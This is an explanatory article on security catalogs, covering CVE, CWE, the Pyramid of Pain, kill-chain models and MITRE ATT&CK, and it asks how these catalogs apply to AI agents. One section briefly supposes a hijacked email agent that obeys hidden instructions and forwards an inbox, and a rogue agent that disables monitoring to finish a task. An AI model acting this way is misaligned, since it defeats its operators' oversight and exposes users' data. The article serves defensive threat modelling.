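# Attacker behavior catalogs such as MITRE ATT&amp;CK, and their use for recording what AI agents do

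## Two ways to list what can go wrong: flaws and behavior

In computer security, a behavior catalog is a list of the things attackers do, arranged by what they want to achieve and how they go about it. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of observed attacker behavior maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. Security staff use such catalogs to describe break-ins in common terms and to check which kinds of attack their monitoring would detect. They also use an older kind of reference, the flaw list, which records defects in software and hardware so that someone can fix them. More recently, researchers have begun to describe what AI agents do in the same way as what human attackers do, and in 2026 some researchers drew up catalogs for agents that act against their operators.

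### Flaws, and what a list of them is good for

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that someone can use to read or alter data without permission, or to put a system out of action. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. Suppose a web server should let visitors read the files in one folder only. If its programmers forgot to check file names for "../", which means "go up one folder", a visitor can use it to read a file elsewhere on the machine. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the request containing "../" is the exploit.

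Two public lists cover flaws of this sort. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each individual vulnerability a number so that two parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw and can tie it to specific versions of the code, according to the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD (2022). CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake behind vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The forgotten check in one vendor's server would get a CVE number, while the general mistake, failing to confine a file path to its folder, is entry 22 in CWE. A single type can have many instances. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that other visitors' browsers then run, has been familiar for decades, yet it accounted for over 8,000 of the roughly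 48,000 CVEs of 2025, according to the technology news site The Stack.

CVE is useful because its entries are narrow. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organization with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. Two problems count as separate vulnerabilities if each can be fixed independently. The record must name at least one affected product and the type of flaw, and should name the versions that contain the fix. Each entry therefore has an organization responsible for it and usually a fix, and a defender can check for the flaw by looking up which version a machine runs or trying the exploit again. The program also numbers flaws that have no fix yet, and for these a fix may come late or never.

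Defenders can measure their progress on entries like these because each one is either fixed or not. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecommunications company, looked at a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

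### Why a flaw list cannot close

The monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data set from the AI research group Epoch AI, add up to 109,348 new CVEs between January 1 and December 5, 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. There were 17,223 in November, about four times as many as in January. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast a median of about 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). At November's pace, the total will pass the top of that interval before the year ends.

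Better searching probably explains much of the rise. Epoch AI notes a large jump around April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds vulnerabilities on its own. By May 22, its users had identified more than ten thousand serious bugs, not all of them public. Reporting habits also affect the count. When the Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024, it issued them for thousands of bug fixes carried back to older versions. The yearly count therefore measures the flaws people found and chose to publish. Nobody knows how many remain, and a lower count could mean that software has fewer flaws or that fewer people are looking for them.

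The list of flaw types also grows, but more slowly. CWE reached version 5.0 on October 28, 2026, twenty years after the program began. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that this version has 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. One new entry covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the implemented circuit. The CVE Program allows for new vulnerabilities even in unchanged code when outside conditions change, such as when faster computers make an old encryption method breakable.

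A list of every flaw would still miss a great deal, because much harm uses no flaw. In Verizon's data, attackers most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability, in 31% of breaches. Another 16% began with phishing, 13% with the abuse of passwords and other credentials, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a similar share for exploits, 32% of the intrusions Mandiant handled in 2025. Verizon's chart of first steps leaves out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, so the share of all breaches that began with a flaw is probably lower. Attackers also abuse credentials after the first step. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security, puts the share of breaches with credential abuse anywhere in the attack at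 39%.

A login with a stolen password looks to the software like any other login. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes how brokers package stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware gangs, who can then concentrate on spreading through the network and extorting the victim. The victim can change the password but has no software flaw to patch. The CVE Program deliberately keeps such cases off its list of vulnerabilities. Under its rules, a well-documented change of settings by an authorized user should not count as a vulnerability, and general-purpose malicious software must not. A flaw in a product that was never publicly available should not get a CVE number.

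CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes a broader definition from a glossary by the US standards agency NIST, under which a vulnerability may also lie in an organization's security procedures or internal controls. By that definition, a company that lets staff log in with only a password has a vulnerability. This is sensible for managing risk, but "weak control of passwords" has no supplier and no patched version, so the broader list loses the properties that made the narrow one useful. The narrow list also remains relevant. Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, and the incidents behind that result predate the surge in bugs found by AI.

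### Indicators, behavior and the Pyramid of Pain

A defender who cannot remove every flaw has to look for evidence of attacks, which security staff call indicators. Typical indicators are the hash of a malicious file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and the internet address an attacker connects from. Investigators publish indicators after an incident, and other organizations load them into their monitoring tools. In February 2013, Mandiant released a report on a hacking group it called APT1, with many indicators attached. David Bianco, a security practitioner, thought almost no one was using them effectively, because people discussed the long list of domain names and paid little attention to an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools.

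Bianco responded with a blog post, "The Pyramid of Pain", on March 1, 2013, and published a sequel, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), within a week. The pyramid ranks kinds of evidence by how much trouble it causes an attacker when a defender can recognize and block each kind. Bianco added the lowest level, file hashes, in January 2014.

| Evidence, from the base upward | Example | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
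|---|---|---|
| File hash | Fingerprint of one malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |
| Internet address | The machine an attack comes from | Switch to another, often for free |
| Domain name | A site registered for the attack | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two to become visible |
| Network and host artifacts | An oddly spelled browser label in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it |
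| Tools | A password cracker | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Logging in with stolen password hashes | Learn a new way of working |

The last row of the table, the tip of the pyramid, is behavior. A tactic is the goal of a step, such as stealing credentials; a technique is a general way of reaching that goal; a procedure is the exact way one attacker carried out the technique on one occasion. Bianco claims that behavior is the hardest thing for an attacker to change. His example is "pass-the-hash", in which an intruder logs in with the stored, scrambled form of a password without learning the password. A defender who looks for one tool that does this loses track of the intruder when the tool changes. If the defender can instead recognize the logins themselves in the Windows logs, changing tools does not help the intruder. An attacker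 whose behavior is detected this way at every step has to give up or start from scratch.

Bianco argued this from examples. He did not time attackers' retraining, count how many gave up, or compare defenders who watched for behavior with those who watched for addresses, and in the sequel he told readers to expect some guesswork in placing evidence on the pyramid. More than a decade later, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) still presented it as an idea in *Summiting the Pyramid*, and their center at MITRE had built a detection method on it in 2023. The claim hardly needs data at the lower levels, since anyone can flip a bit in a file. It is less certain at the top, because the effort of learning a new technique depends on the attacker and falls when a ready-made program or an AI model supplies the knowledge. Verizon found that the median attacker had used AI to help with 15 documented techniques,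 and that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved uncommon techniques. Attackers were mostly using AI to repeat known behavior, which fits Bianco's argument but does not test it, because the figures do not cover what those attackers did after a defender had blocked one of their techniques.

Behavior is hard to use as evidence of an intrusion because administrators log in remotely, copy files and run scripts all day, and intruders do the same things. A matching file hash is close to proof that a file is a known malicious one, since two different files almost never share a hash.

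### AI agents and three ways they do harm

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work toward a goal. It works in a loop, taking a step, receiving the result and choosing the next step. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model together with software that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. Operators can deploy agents with little or no human oversight.

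Harm by an agent falls into three cases, according to where the harmful aim comes from:

- A misused agent does harm because the person directing it wants the harm. A criminal, for example, tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and copy the patient records.
- A hijacked agent does harm because an outsider has manipulated its inputs, tools or memory. An agent that sorts email might process a message containing hidden instructions and forward the whole inbox to a stranger.
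- A rogue agent acts against the intent of its developer or operator without an outside attacker. Told to finish a programming job, it might switch off the monitoring that stood in its way.

CAISI makes much the same distinctions. Its notice covers attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. It does not cover the use of agents for cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the policy institute IISD, separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control. In practice the cases can be hard to tell apart. An agent might copy a password file in any of the three, and a log of the action alone may not be enough to tell which one it was.

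Flaws play a different part in each case. A misused agent may exploit flaws in the victim's systems while working as its user wishes. Hijacking is closer to an ordinary software defect, because the product treats a stranger's text as an order. The CVE Program does not let its members refuse to assign a CVE number merely because a product uses AI. A rogue agent may need only the permissions its operator properly granted, so it resembles an authorized user, whose changes the CVE rules exclude.

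Both kinds of list are subject to completeness uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a risk model or catalog has left out something that matters. An analyst can roughly estimate how often a known type of attack happens and correct the estimate later, but can't do this for an attack that nobody has thought of. FIRST could forecast how many CVEs there would be in 2026, with an interval around the number, but couldn't name the flaws. A catalog of observed behavior has a similar gap, since it lacks a new method until somebody sees it used. Its list of goals may be more complete, because attackers keep inventing methods, but the goals those methods serve, such as getting in or taking data out, are few enough for a person to check for omissions. That reasoning is based on human attackers, though, and a rogue AI agent might have goals that no human attacker ever had. The questions for AI agents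 are which kind of list suits misuse, hijacking and rogue action, and whether either kind can support a claim that nothing important is missing.

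## The Lockheed Martin kill chain of 2011

A kill chain is a model of an attack as an ordered series of stages, and a defender can stop the attack by interrupting any one of them. The term comes from US military targeting, where the steps are to find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess the result. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to hacking in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were concerned with patient, well-funded groups that stole secrets from governments and their contractors, sometimes by exploiting flaws for which no patch existed. They rejected the usual assumptions that incident response should start after the break-in and that a fixable flaw was the cause.

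### The seven stages

The stages assume that the attacker sends the victim something harmful, typically a document with malicious software inside.

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses targets and researches them, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings. Statistics on visits to the company's website may contain traces of this.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit with a program for remote control and hides both in a file such as a PDF. This happens on the attacker's own machines, so a defender sees only the result, in the way the file is packed.
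3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the victim. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB drives. The defender can examine the message and the address it came from, and an alert employee may report it.
4. Exploitation: the file triggers the attacker's code, usually through a flaw in an application or the operating system, though the attacker may simply trick the user into running it. Monitoring software on the machine may notice.
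5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which lets the attacker come back. It leaves new files on the machine.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can then operate the machine by hand. The outgoing traffic crosses the defender's network.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically collecting data, encrypting it and copying it out. Audit logs, which record who opened or changed what, may show this.

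Cloppert's *Security Intelligence*, a series of articles for the security training organization SANS, describes more fully what defenders can see, using a six-stage version of the kill chain. Reconnaissance is often indistinguishable from normal browsing. Weaponization is the only stage the victim never sees happen, but a defender can take the delivered file apart to learn how the attacker packed it, and attackers often reuse the same packing in later attacks.

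### The table of defensive actions

Hutchins and colleagues made a table that pairs the seven stages with six kinds of action from US Defense Department doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Its cells list measures that a defender could use, and the row for command and control has the most entries. For example, at the exploitation stage, monitoring software detects an exploit, a patch denies it, and a memory protection called data execution prevention disrupts it once it has started.

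| Action | Measure | Effect on the attacker's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Network intrusion detection system | Raises an alarm when traffic matches a known pattern |
| Deny | Firewall access list | Blocks connections to listed addresses |
| Disrupt | Network intrusion prevention system | Cuts off matching traffic as it passes |
| Degrade | Tarpit | Answers so slowly that the connection is of little use |
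| Deceive | DNS redirect | Answers a lookup of the attacker's domain name with the address of a machine the defender controls |
| Destroy | None | |

The last cell is probably empty because a company has few lawful ways to destroy someone else's server. Of the table's 42 cells, 22 contain a measure. Patching, the remedy that a list of flaws supports, appears in only one. Defenders can use the empty cells to see where to invest.

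The paper also proposes tracking how defenses perform across repeated attacks. In its example, one group attacks three times in seven months, and the defenders record whether they could block the attacker at each stage, only detect the attacker, or do neither. In December they block the delivery and discover a new exploit. In March the group reuses the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route. This defeats the defenses at those two stages, but another measure stops the attack. By June the defenders have measures in place at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

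### The intrusion attempts of March 2009

The paper describes three attempts by one adversary against Lockheed Martin. On March 3, 2009, five employees, all of whom had received similar messages before, got an email from a sender posing as someone at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented on February 19 but did not patch until March 10. Opening the file would have displayed a harmless form and unpacked a hidden installer, which was encrypted with a simple algorithm and an 8-bit key. The form was an exact copy of one on the AIAA's website, so the analysts could tell that the attacker had visited the site. The installer would have set up a backdoor that reported to a fixed internet address through valid web requests.

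The next day, the same account sent a second email to different people, this time about a missile defense conference. The sender had connected to the webmail service from a different internet address, but the exploit, the key and the installer were the same, and the defenders used these repeated features to block the email.

On March 23 an email arrived from a new account with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and no text. The attached PowerPoint file contained an exploit for a flaw, later numbered CVE-2009-0556, that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The other two attempts did not use unknown flaws. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it on May 12, 50 days after the email.

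| Stage | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Simple algorithm, first key | Same algorithm, same key | Same algorithm, new key |
| Delivery: account | First account | Same account | New account |
| Delivery: sender's internet address | First address | Second address | Second address |
| Exploitation | Known Acrobat flaw, no patch yet | Same flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
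| Installation | Installer and backdoor | Identical files | Identical files |
| Command and control | One server address | Same address | Same address |

Patching could not have stopped any of the three attempts, because no patch existed when each one arrived. The defenders recognized the third attempt by its overlap with the first two. Hutchins and colleagues do not specify which shared feature led to the detection, but they report that the team stopped the attempt on delivery, which suggests it was the sender's address or the way the file was packed. The new key changed the encrypted bytes, but an 8-bit key has only 256 possible values, so anyone who knew the algorithm could try them all.

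This is the founding example of catching an unknown flaw through known behavior, though "behavior" has to be read loosely. Most of the repeated items, two internet addresses and a set of identical files, belong near the base of Bianco's pyramid, and the attacker could easily have replaced them. At the top of the pyramid, the attempts shared a method, a deceptive email whose attachment installs a backdoor, but it was too common among such groups to identify this one. The defense therefore worked because the attacker reused easily replaced items. The paper argues that attackers have to reuse their tools and servers for an intrusion to be worthwhile. That is plausible, but the evidence is one case chosen by the team whose work it illustrates, and it could not include any attempts the team missed.

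The case also qualifies the paper's best-known claim, that a single mitigation is enough to break the chain and thwart the adversary. Blocking one stage ended the attempt of March 3, but the attacker tried again the next day. Twelve years later, Hutchins took a more cautious view in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023), which proposed a ten-stage chain for operations ranging from espionage to scams and election interference. They wrote that breaking one link can disrupt at least part of an operation, but a defender has to break many to disrupt it comprehensively.

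### Objections and replies

The first six of the seven stages deal with getting in. The seventh has to cover everything the attacker does afterwards, which can take months and thousands of small steps, as Engel pointed out in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (2014). Engel also objected that the model depends on malware, since the exploitation and installation stages are relevant only if the attacker uses an exploit or installs something. Verizon's figures on stolen credentials have since strengthened this objection, because an intruder who logs in with someone's password may skip weaponization, exploitation and installation.

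Engel's complaint that the first three stages are beyond a defender's influence is weaker. The attacker does carry out weaponization out of sight, but in March 2009 evidence from the second and third stages allowed the team to act early. Engel wanted defenders to concentrate on the seventh stage and buy software that detects changes in how users and computers behave. Engel's company, LightCyber, worked in that field.

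The kill chain describes insider attacks least well. Patrick Reidy, a former chief information security officer of the FBI, called the model excellent for attacks in the 2013 presentation *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, but added that it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who copies secret files already has an account and needs no exploit. According to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), Reidy thought the most useful evidence against insiders came from software that tracks each employee's habits and how they change, and from the personnel department's knowledge of who was facing discipline or dismissal. He considered the personnel department's knowledge much more valuable. None of the chain's seven stages has a place for a disciplinary record, and catalogs made specifically for insiders came later.

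Critics also object that attacks do not follow a fixed sequence. Microsoft's guide to the model notes that attackers do not always go through every stage. Cloppert had already conceded much of this in the SANS series, writing that some stages may happen in parallel, that the earlier ones may occur in a different order, and that what matters is how far the attacker has got. Nimmo and Hutchins likewise treat their ten links as modular, so an operation need not include all of them. Allowing for these variations keeps the chain valid as a description, but it weakens the argument that blocking one stage defeats the attacker. That argument relies on the attacker needing the blocked stage, and if stages are optional, a defender may block one that the next attacker skips.

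*Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) addresses the complaint about the crowded seventh stage by breaking it into steps in two additional chains, drawing on several years of simulating attacks for companies. In the internal chain, the intruder explores the network, exploits further machines, gains higher privileges and moves toward the systems that matter. In the target manipulation chain, the intruder studies those systems, breaks into them, builds software to subvert them, installs it and sets it off. Malone gave each step a typical duration, from one second for the final execution to as much as three months for learning how a specialized system works. The shortest times add up to a little over three weeks and the longest to more than six months. A defender can stop the attack by finding and removing the intruder in less time than that.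 The durations are a practitioner's estimates, not published measurements, and other attackers may be much faster.

Cost is a more practical difficulty. Howard (2026), in *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, accepts the theory that an intruder who gets around the defense at one step still has to pass the later ones, and notes that mature groups string together 20 to 60 techniques. Until recently, however, Howard considered the approach a failed strategy for most organizations, because only large ones could afford to turn reports about attackers into specific defenses for every tool they own. Howard now expects AI to make this affordable, partly because Tidal Cyber, a security company Howard advises, has used a language model to extract some 20,000 examples of procedures from public reports. Someone still has to turn those examples into rules that do not block legitimate work, which is harder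 than extracting them.

Muller (2024) criticizes the chain for a different reason in *Cybersecurity in practice*. After observing and interviewing security staff between 2018 and 2023, Muller argued that the chain's predefined categories influence which events staff recognize as threats. For example, an analyst who sorts every alert into the seven stages may find no stage that fits one of Reidy's insiders, such as an authorized user opening files at an unusual hour. Defenders can add stages, as Malone did, but they usually do so after an attack has exposed the gap.

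### The Unified Kill Chain

The most systematic revision is Paul Pols's Unified Kill Chain. According to Microsoft, Pols developed it in 2017 with the Dutch security company Fox-IT and Leiden University by combining elements of the Lockheed Martin chain and MITRE ATT&CK. *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Pols's master's thesis at Leiden, first compares existing models. Pols then revised the combined model using case studies of attacks staged by Fox-IT's own testers and real attacks by Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

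The result has 18 phases in three groups. The first group covers getting in: reconnaissance, resource development, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defense evasion, and command and control. The second covers movement through the network: pivoting (using one captured machine to reach others), discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access, and lateral movement. The third is collection, exfiltration, impact, and objectives (the wider purpose of the attack). An intruder may skip or repeat phases, and may go through the middle group many times before reaching the data.

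This deals with much of Engel's criticism. Social engineering has its own phase, and the months inside the network are divided among several phases. Insiders still fit awkwardly, though they can enter the model at the second group. The extra detail also weakens the sequence. Because attackers can skip and repeat phases, the model predicts their next step less reliably than one in which each stage has to follow the last.

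### What the order of stages adds

An ordered model lets an analyst infer what a monitoring tool missed from what it detected. Suppose a tool detects a backdoor contacting its server. If the intrusion followed the chain, delivery, exploitation and installation have already succeeded, so analysts know to search earlier logs for each of them. Another article in the SANS series describes this analysis as moving backward along the chain. Less mature teams often get stuck somewhere between installation and delivery. They then cannot recognize the same group's next delivery, and will again discover the intrusion only after the break-in.

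Analysts can also reason forward from a blocked attack. Even after a filter has stopped a malicious email, Hutchins and colleagues advise analyzing the attachment to find out what it would have done. It may contain a new exploit or a backdoor that connects to a new address, and the same group may deliver either one again by a route that the filter does not cover.

Microsoft describes ATT&CK as having stages similar to the kill chain's, but in no linear order. An analyst who finds that someone has stolen passwords from a server can look up the known ways of doing so, but the entry's place in the table does not by itself show what the intruder did before or will do next.

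Defenders can also use the order of the stages to judge urgency. MITRE (2012) treated exploitation as the dividing line, after which defenders have to respond to an incident and protect their organization's critical systems. Researchers can also attach quantities to the stages. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling*, for example, uses the original seven stages to estimate the attacker's costs, and risk analysts can similarly assign each stage a probability of success.

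These inferences assume that the attacker had to go through the earlier stages. An employee with a valid account can start at the seventh stage, and so can an AI agent using access that its operator granted. If an analyst catches either of them copying files, there is no earlier delivery or exploitation to find.

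## MITRE ATT&amp;CK: a catalog of observed attacker behavior

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) began with what intruders do after getting in, all of which the Lockheed Martin kill chain groups into its last stage. *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018; revised March 2020) describes how ATT&CK came about and how MITRE maintains it.

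### The Fort Meade Experiment

ATT&CK was a spin-off of MITRE's Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), according to Computer Weekly (2022). MITRE set up FMX in 2010 and gave researchers a closely monitored part of the company's working network. The researchers assumed that intruders would sometimes get in, and looked for ways to detect them faster. They periodically held exercises in which one team imitated known hacking groups while another searched the collected data for traces of the first team's activity.

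The researchers judged their progress by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer this, they needed a list of that behavior. The attacking team used the list to plan its exercises, and the defending team used it to measure how much it could detect. After such an exercise, the defenders can find out what they missed because the attackers are colleagues, but a company using the list against real intruders cannot check its results this way.

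MITRE completed the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, for Windows office networks, and released it to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. It added macOS, Linux and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems (ICS) in 2020. ATT&CK now has three matrices, called Enterprise, Mobile and ICS, and Enterprise is by far the largest.

### One technique at every level

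Suppose monitoring software on an office computer reports that an unfamiliar program has read the memory of lsass.exe, the Windows process that checks logins and holds credentials of logged-in users. ATT&CK lists this behavior as technique T1003, OS Credential Dumping, which means copying credentials from where an operating system keeps them. Eight kinds of entry or record in the catalog are relevant to this case.

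| Level | What it records | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The goal of a step | Credential Access |
| Technique | A general way of reaching the goal | OS Credential Dumping |
| Sub-technique | A narrower version of the technique | LSASS Memory |
| Procedure | The exact way one attacker did it | APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to insert code into lsass.exe and read out the credentials |
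| Group | A named attacker | APT28, also known as Fancy Bear |
| Software | A program that attackers use | Mimikatz, which extracts credentials from Windows |
| Campaign | Related intrusions over a limited period | One operation in which the attackers dumped credentials |
| Mitigation | A class of preventive measures | Isolating stored credentials from other programs |

Knowing the tactic helps an analyst predict what the intruder will do next. An intruder who collects credentials probably means to log in with them, so the analyst should reset the affected passwords and check for unusual logins on other machines.

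The sub-technique determines where to look for evidence. Besides reading the memory of lsass.exe, an intruder can copy the Security Account Manager, a Windows database of local accounts, or read the files /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow on Linux. These are separate sub-techniques of T1003, and an alarm on lsass.exe would miss both. MITRE gives each sub-technique a single parent technique, even where two would make sense, because multiple parents would make the catalog hard to maintain.

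A procedure can involve several techniques. An analyst would record the APT28 example under PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. Strom and colleagues also warn analysts against filling in steps that a report does not mention. For example, if a report describes an intruder's web traffic without giving the port number, the analyst should not assume the usual one.

On a group's page, MITRE lists what the group's members are believed to have done directly. Anything a program does by itself goes on the program's own page, and the two pages are linked. Finding a particular program often does little to identify who is using it. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, linked Mimikatz to 46 groups, more than any other program in their data.

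The 2020 edition of the design paper did not include campaigns, but by 2022 the catalog contained 14. A campaign's page shows which techniques the attackers used in the same operation, while a group's page combines activity from many years.

MITRE lists mitigations as types of measure and avoids recommending products. For example, Windows can keep credentials in an isolated area that ordinary programs cannot read, which makes dumping them harder. Some entries list no mitigation because the technique has none. In CVE, by contrast, most entries eventually get a patch. Credential dumping will still be possible in some form as long as operating systems have to store credentials, so its entry also includes detection strategies, which suggest what to record and look for.

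### What MITRE admits to the catalog

MITRE generally adds a technique to ATT&CK only if there is evidence that attackers have used it. Most of the evidence comes from public reports by security companies about well-organized groups. According to *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), ATT&CK cites the report that documents each use of a technique by a group or a piece of malware. Readers can therefore check the evidence. MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material as evidence about groups.

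There are exceptions, because Strom and colleagues distinguish four degrees of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe attackers using the technique.
- Reported, non-public: the evidence of use is confidential, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using the technique, but those who know about it cannot share the details.
- Unreported: nobody has evidence of use, but security researchers have published the technique and attackers are likely to adopt it.

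For the last two, MITRE's editors judge the credibility of the source or the likelihood of use. They also decide whether a newly observed behavior becomes a technique, a sub-technique or part of an existing entry. Strom and colleagues call the editing "as much of an art as it is a science". Anyone can send in material, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) credits 12 contributors in its notes for version 20. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support the program's long-term stewardship.

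Two of their worked examples show how they distinguish behavior from flaws. In process injection, an intruder runs malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. Windows and Linux both offer functions for this, and harmless software uses them too, so there is no defect to fix. Many groups do it, in several variations, and detecting it requires monitoring running programs. MITRE therefore made it a technique with sub-techniques.

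In SQL injection, an intruder types database commands into a badly written web form, and the database carries them out. This is also common, but it depends on a flaw in the web application. MITRE mentions it only under Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique that covers attacks on any vulnerable program reachable from the internet. It refers readers to CWE and similar lists for the specifics.

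Because of this rule, a new technique normally enters the catalog only after an attacker has used it, a defender has noticed it, someone has reported it and MITRE has published its next version. MITRE's *Version History* shows that major versions have appeared every April and October since 2021, so the last step alone can take months. A technique that defenders never notice can enter the catalog only if a researcher invents it independently. The catalog is therefore likely to be most complete for behavior that somebody already knows how to detect.

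ATT&CK also inherits the biases of public reporting. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims and investigators never publish the vast majority of the incidents they discover. *SoK*, a 2023 review of ATT&CK research by Roy, Panaousis and colleagues, adds that the catalog's evidence comes mainly from the United States, Europe and other developed regions, and concentrates on a limited number of well-known attackers.

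Saha and colleagues compared version 15.1 of ATT&CK, from April 2024, with Malpedia, another public database of hacking groups and malicious software. ATT&CK had 152 groups and 930 links to reports, while Malpedia had 800 groups and 15,699 links. Of the 839 techniques and sub-techniques in all three ATT&CK matrices, 388 had no link to any group. Attackers may still have used them, since MITRE also accepts evidence from attacks by unnamed groups. These gaps make the group pages a poor guide to everything a group can do.

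Even the reports that MITRE cites contain more than ATT&CK records. Saha and colleagues searched 920 of them for ATT&CK technique numbers. Only 122 reports, covering 63 groups, used these numbers, but they included 470 different ones. ATT&CK linked only 451 techniques to all 152 of its groups combined. The search may have counted some techniques mentioned only in passing, but it also missed any that a report described without giving the number. Saha and colleagues plausibly conclude that contributors do not extract techniques systematically.

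### Growth since 2015

Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on October 13, 2026. Its Enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The figures for 2022 come from *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024), and those for 2024 come from Saha and colleagues.

| Version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public version, May 2015 | 96 | None | 96 |
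| 2022 | 193 | 401 | 594 |
| Version 15.1, April 2024 | 202 | 435 | 637 |
| Version 19, April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| Version 20, October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

The catalog's growth since 2015 is hard to measure because MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 and turned some existing techniques into sub-techniques. Rundll32, for example, a way of running malicious code through a legitimate Windows program, used to be a technique and is now a sub-technique. The scope has also widened from Windows to other operating systems and the cloud. The number of techniques has grown by a factor of 2.4, while the total including sub-techniques is more than seven times as high. The figures from 2022 onward are easier to compare, and the total rose by 19% in four years.

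CVE grows much faster than ATT&CK. It has gained more than 100,000 entries so far in 2026, while ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix gained nine between its April and October versions.

The gap exists mainly because CVE counts individual flaws, while an ATT&CK technique is a category that can hold any number of cases. A thousand new flaws in web servers would produce a thousand CVEs but might not add anything to ATT&CK, because the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application already covers them. CWE is a fairer comparison because its entries are also categories, and it too grows slowly.

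The comparison does show that a behavior catalog can stay small enough for people to study. A security team can read 706 entries and decide which ones matter to it, which no team can do with a year's CVEs. The comparison also shows that MITRE's editors have fit most of what they see into existing categories.

The number of techniques in the catalog depends on how much attackers do, how much of it defenders report and how readily MITRE creates new entries, and these causes cannot be separated using the total alone. In 2020, for example, MITRE deliberately reduced the number of techniques to make the catalog more manageable, without any change in what attackers were doing. Slow growth therefore does not show that the catalog is nearly complete or that attackers seldom invent anything, since an invention may count as a new procedure under an old technique.

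### Redrawing the goals: Defense Evasion

Tactics change less often than techniques. Strom and colleagues expected tactics to stay relatively static because attackers' goals are unlikely to change. But the number of tactics has grown from nine in 2015 to 15, and the latest addition came from splitting an existing tactic.

Until April 2026, the Defense Evasion tactic covered everything an intruder does to avoid detection. The security company D3 Security called it the framework's most bloated tactic in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026). In version 19, MITRE replaced it with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, which differ in the intruder's intent. Stealth covers attempts to go unnoticed while the defenses keep working, such as giving a malicious program the name of a legitimate one. Defense Impairment covers attempts to damage the defenses, such as switching off antivirus software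 or stopping a computer from keeping logs.

Hiding from defenders and disabling their defenses call for different responses. To find a hidden intruder, a defender has to pick out small differences in activity that looks normal. Disabling a defense is itself an event, so a defender can set an alarm for when a security program stops or a machine stops sending logs. MITRE had split a tactic before. The original matrix treated data theft as a single tactic, Exfiltration. Strom and colleagues later made Collection a separate tactic, because gathering data and sending it out happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places.

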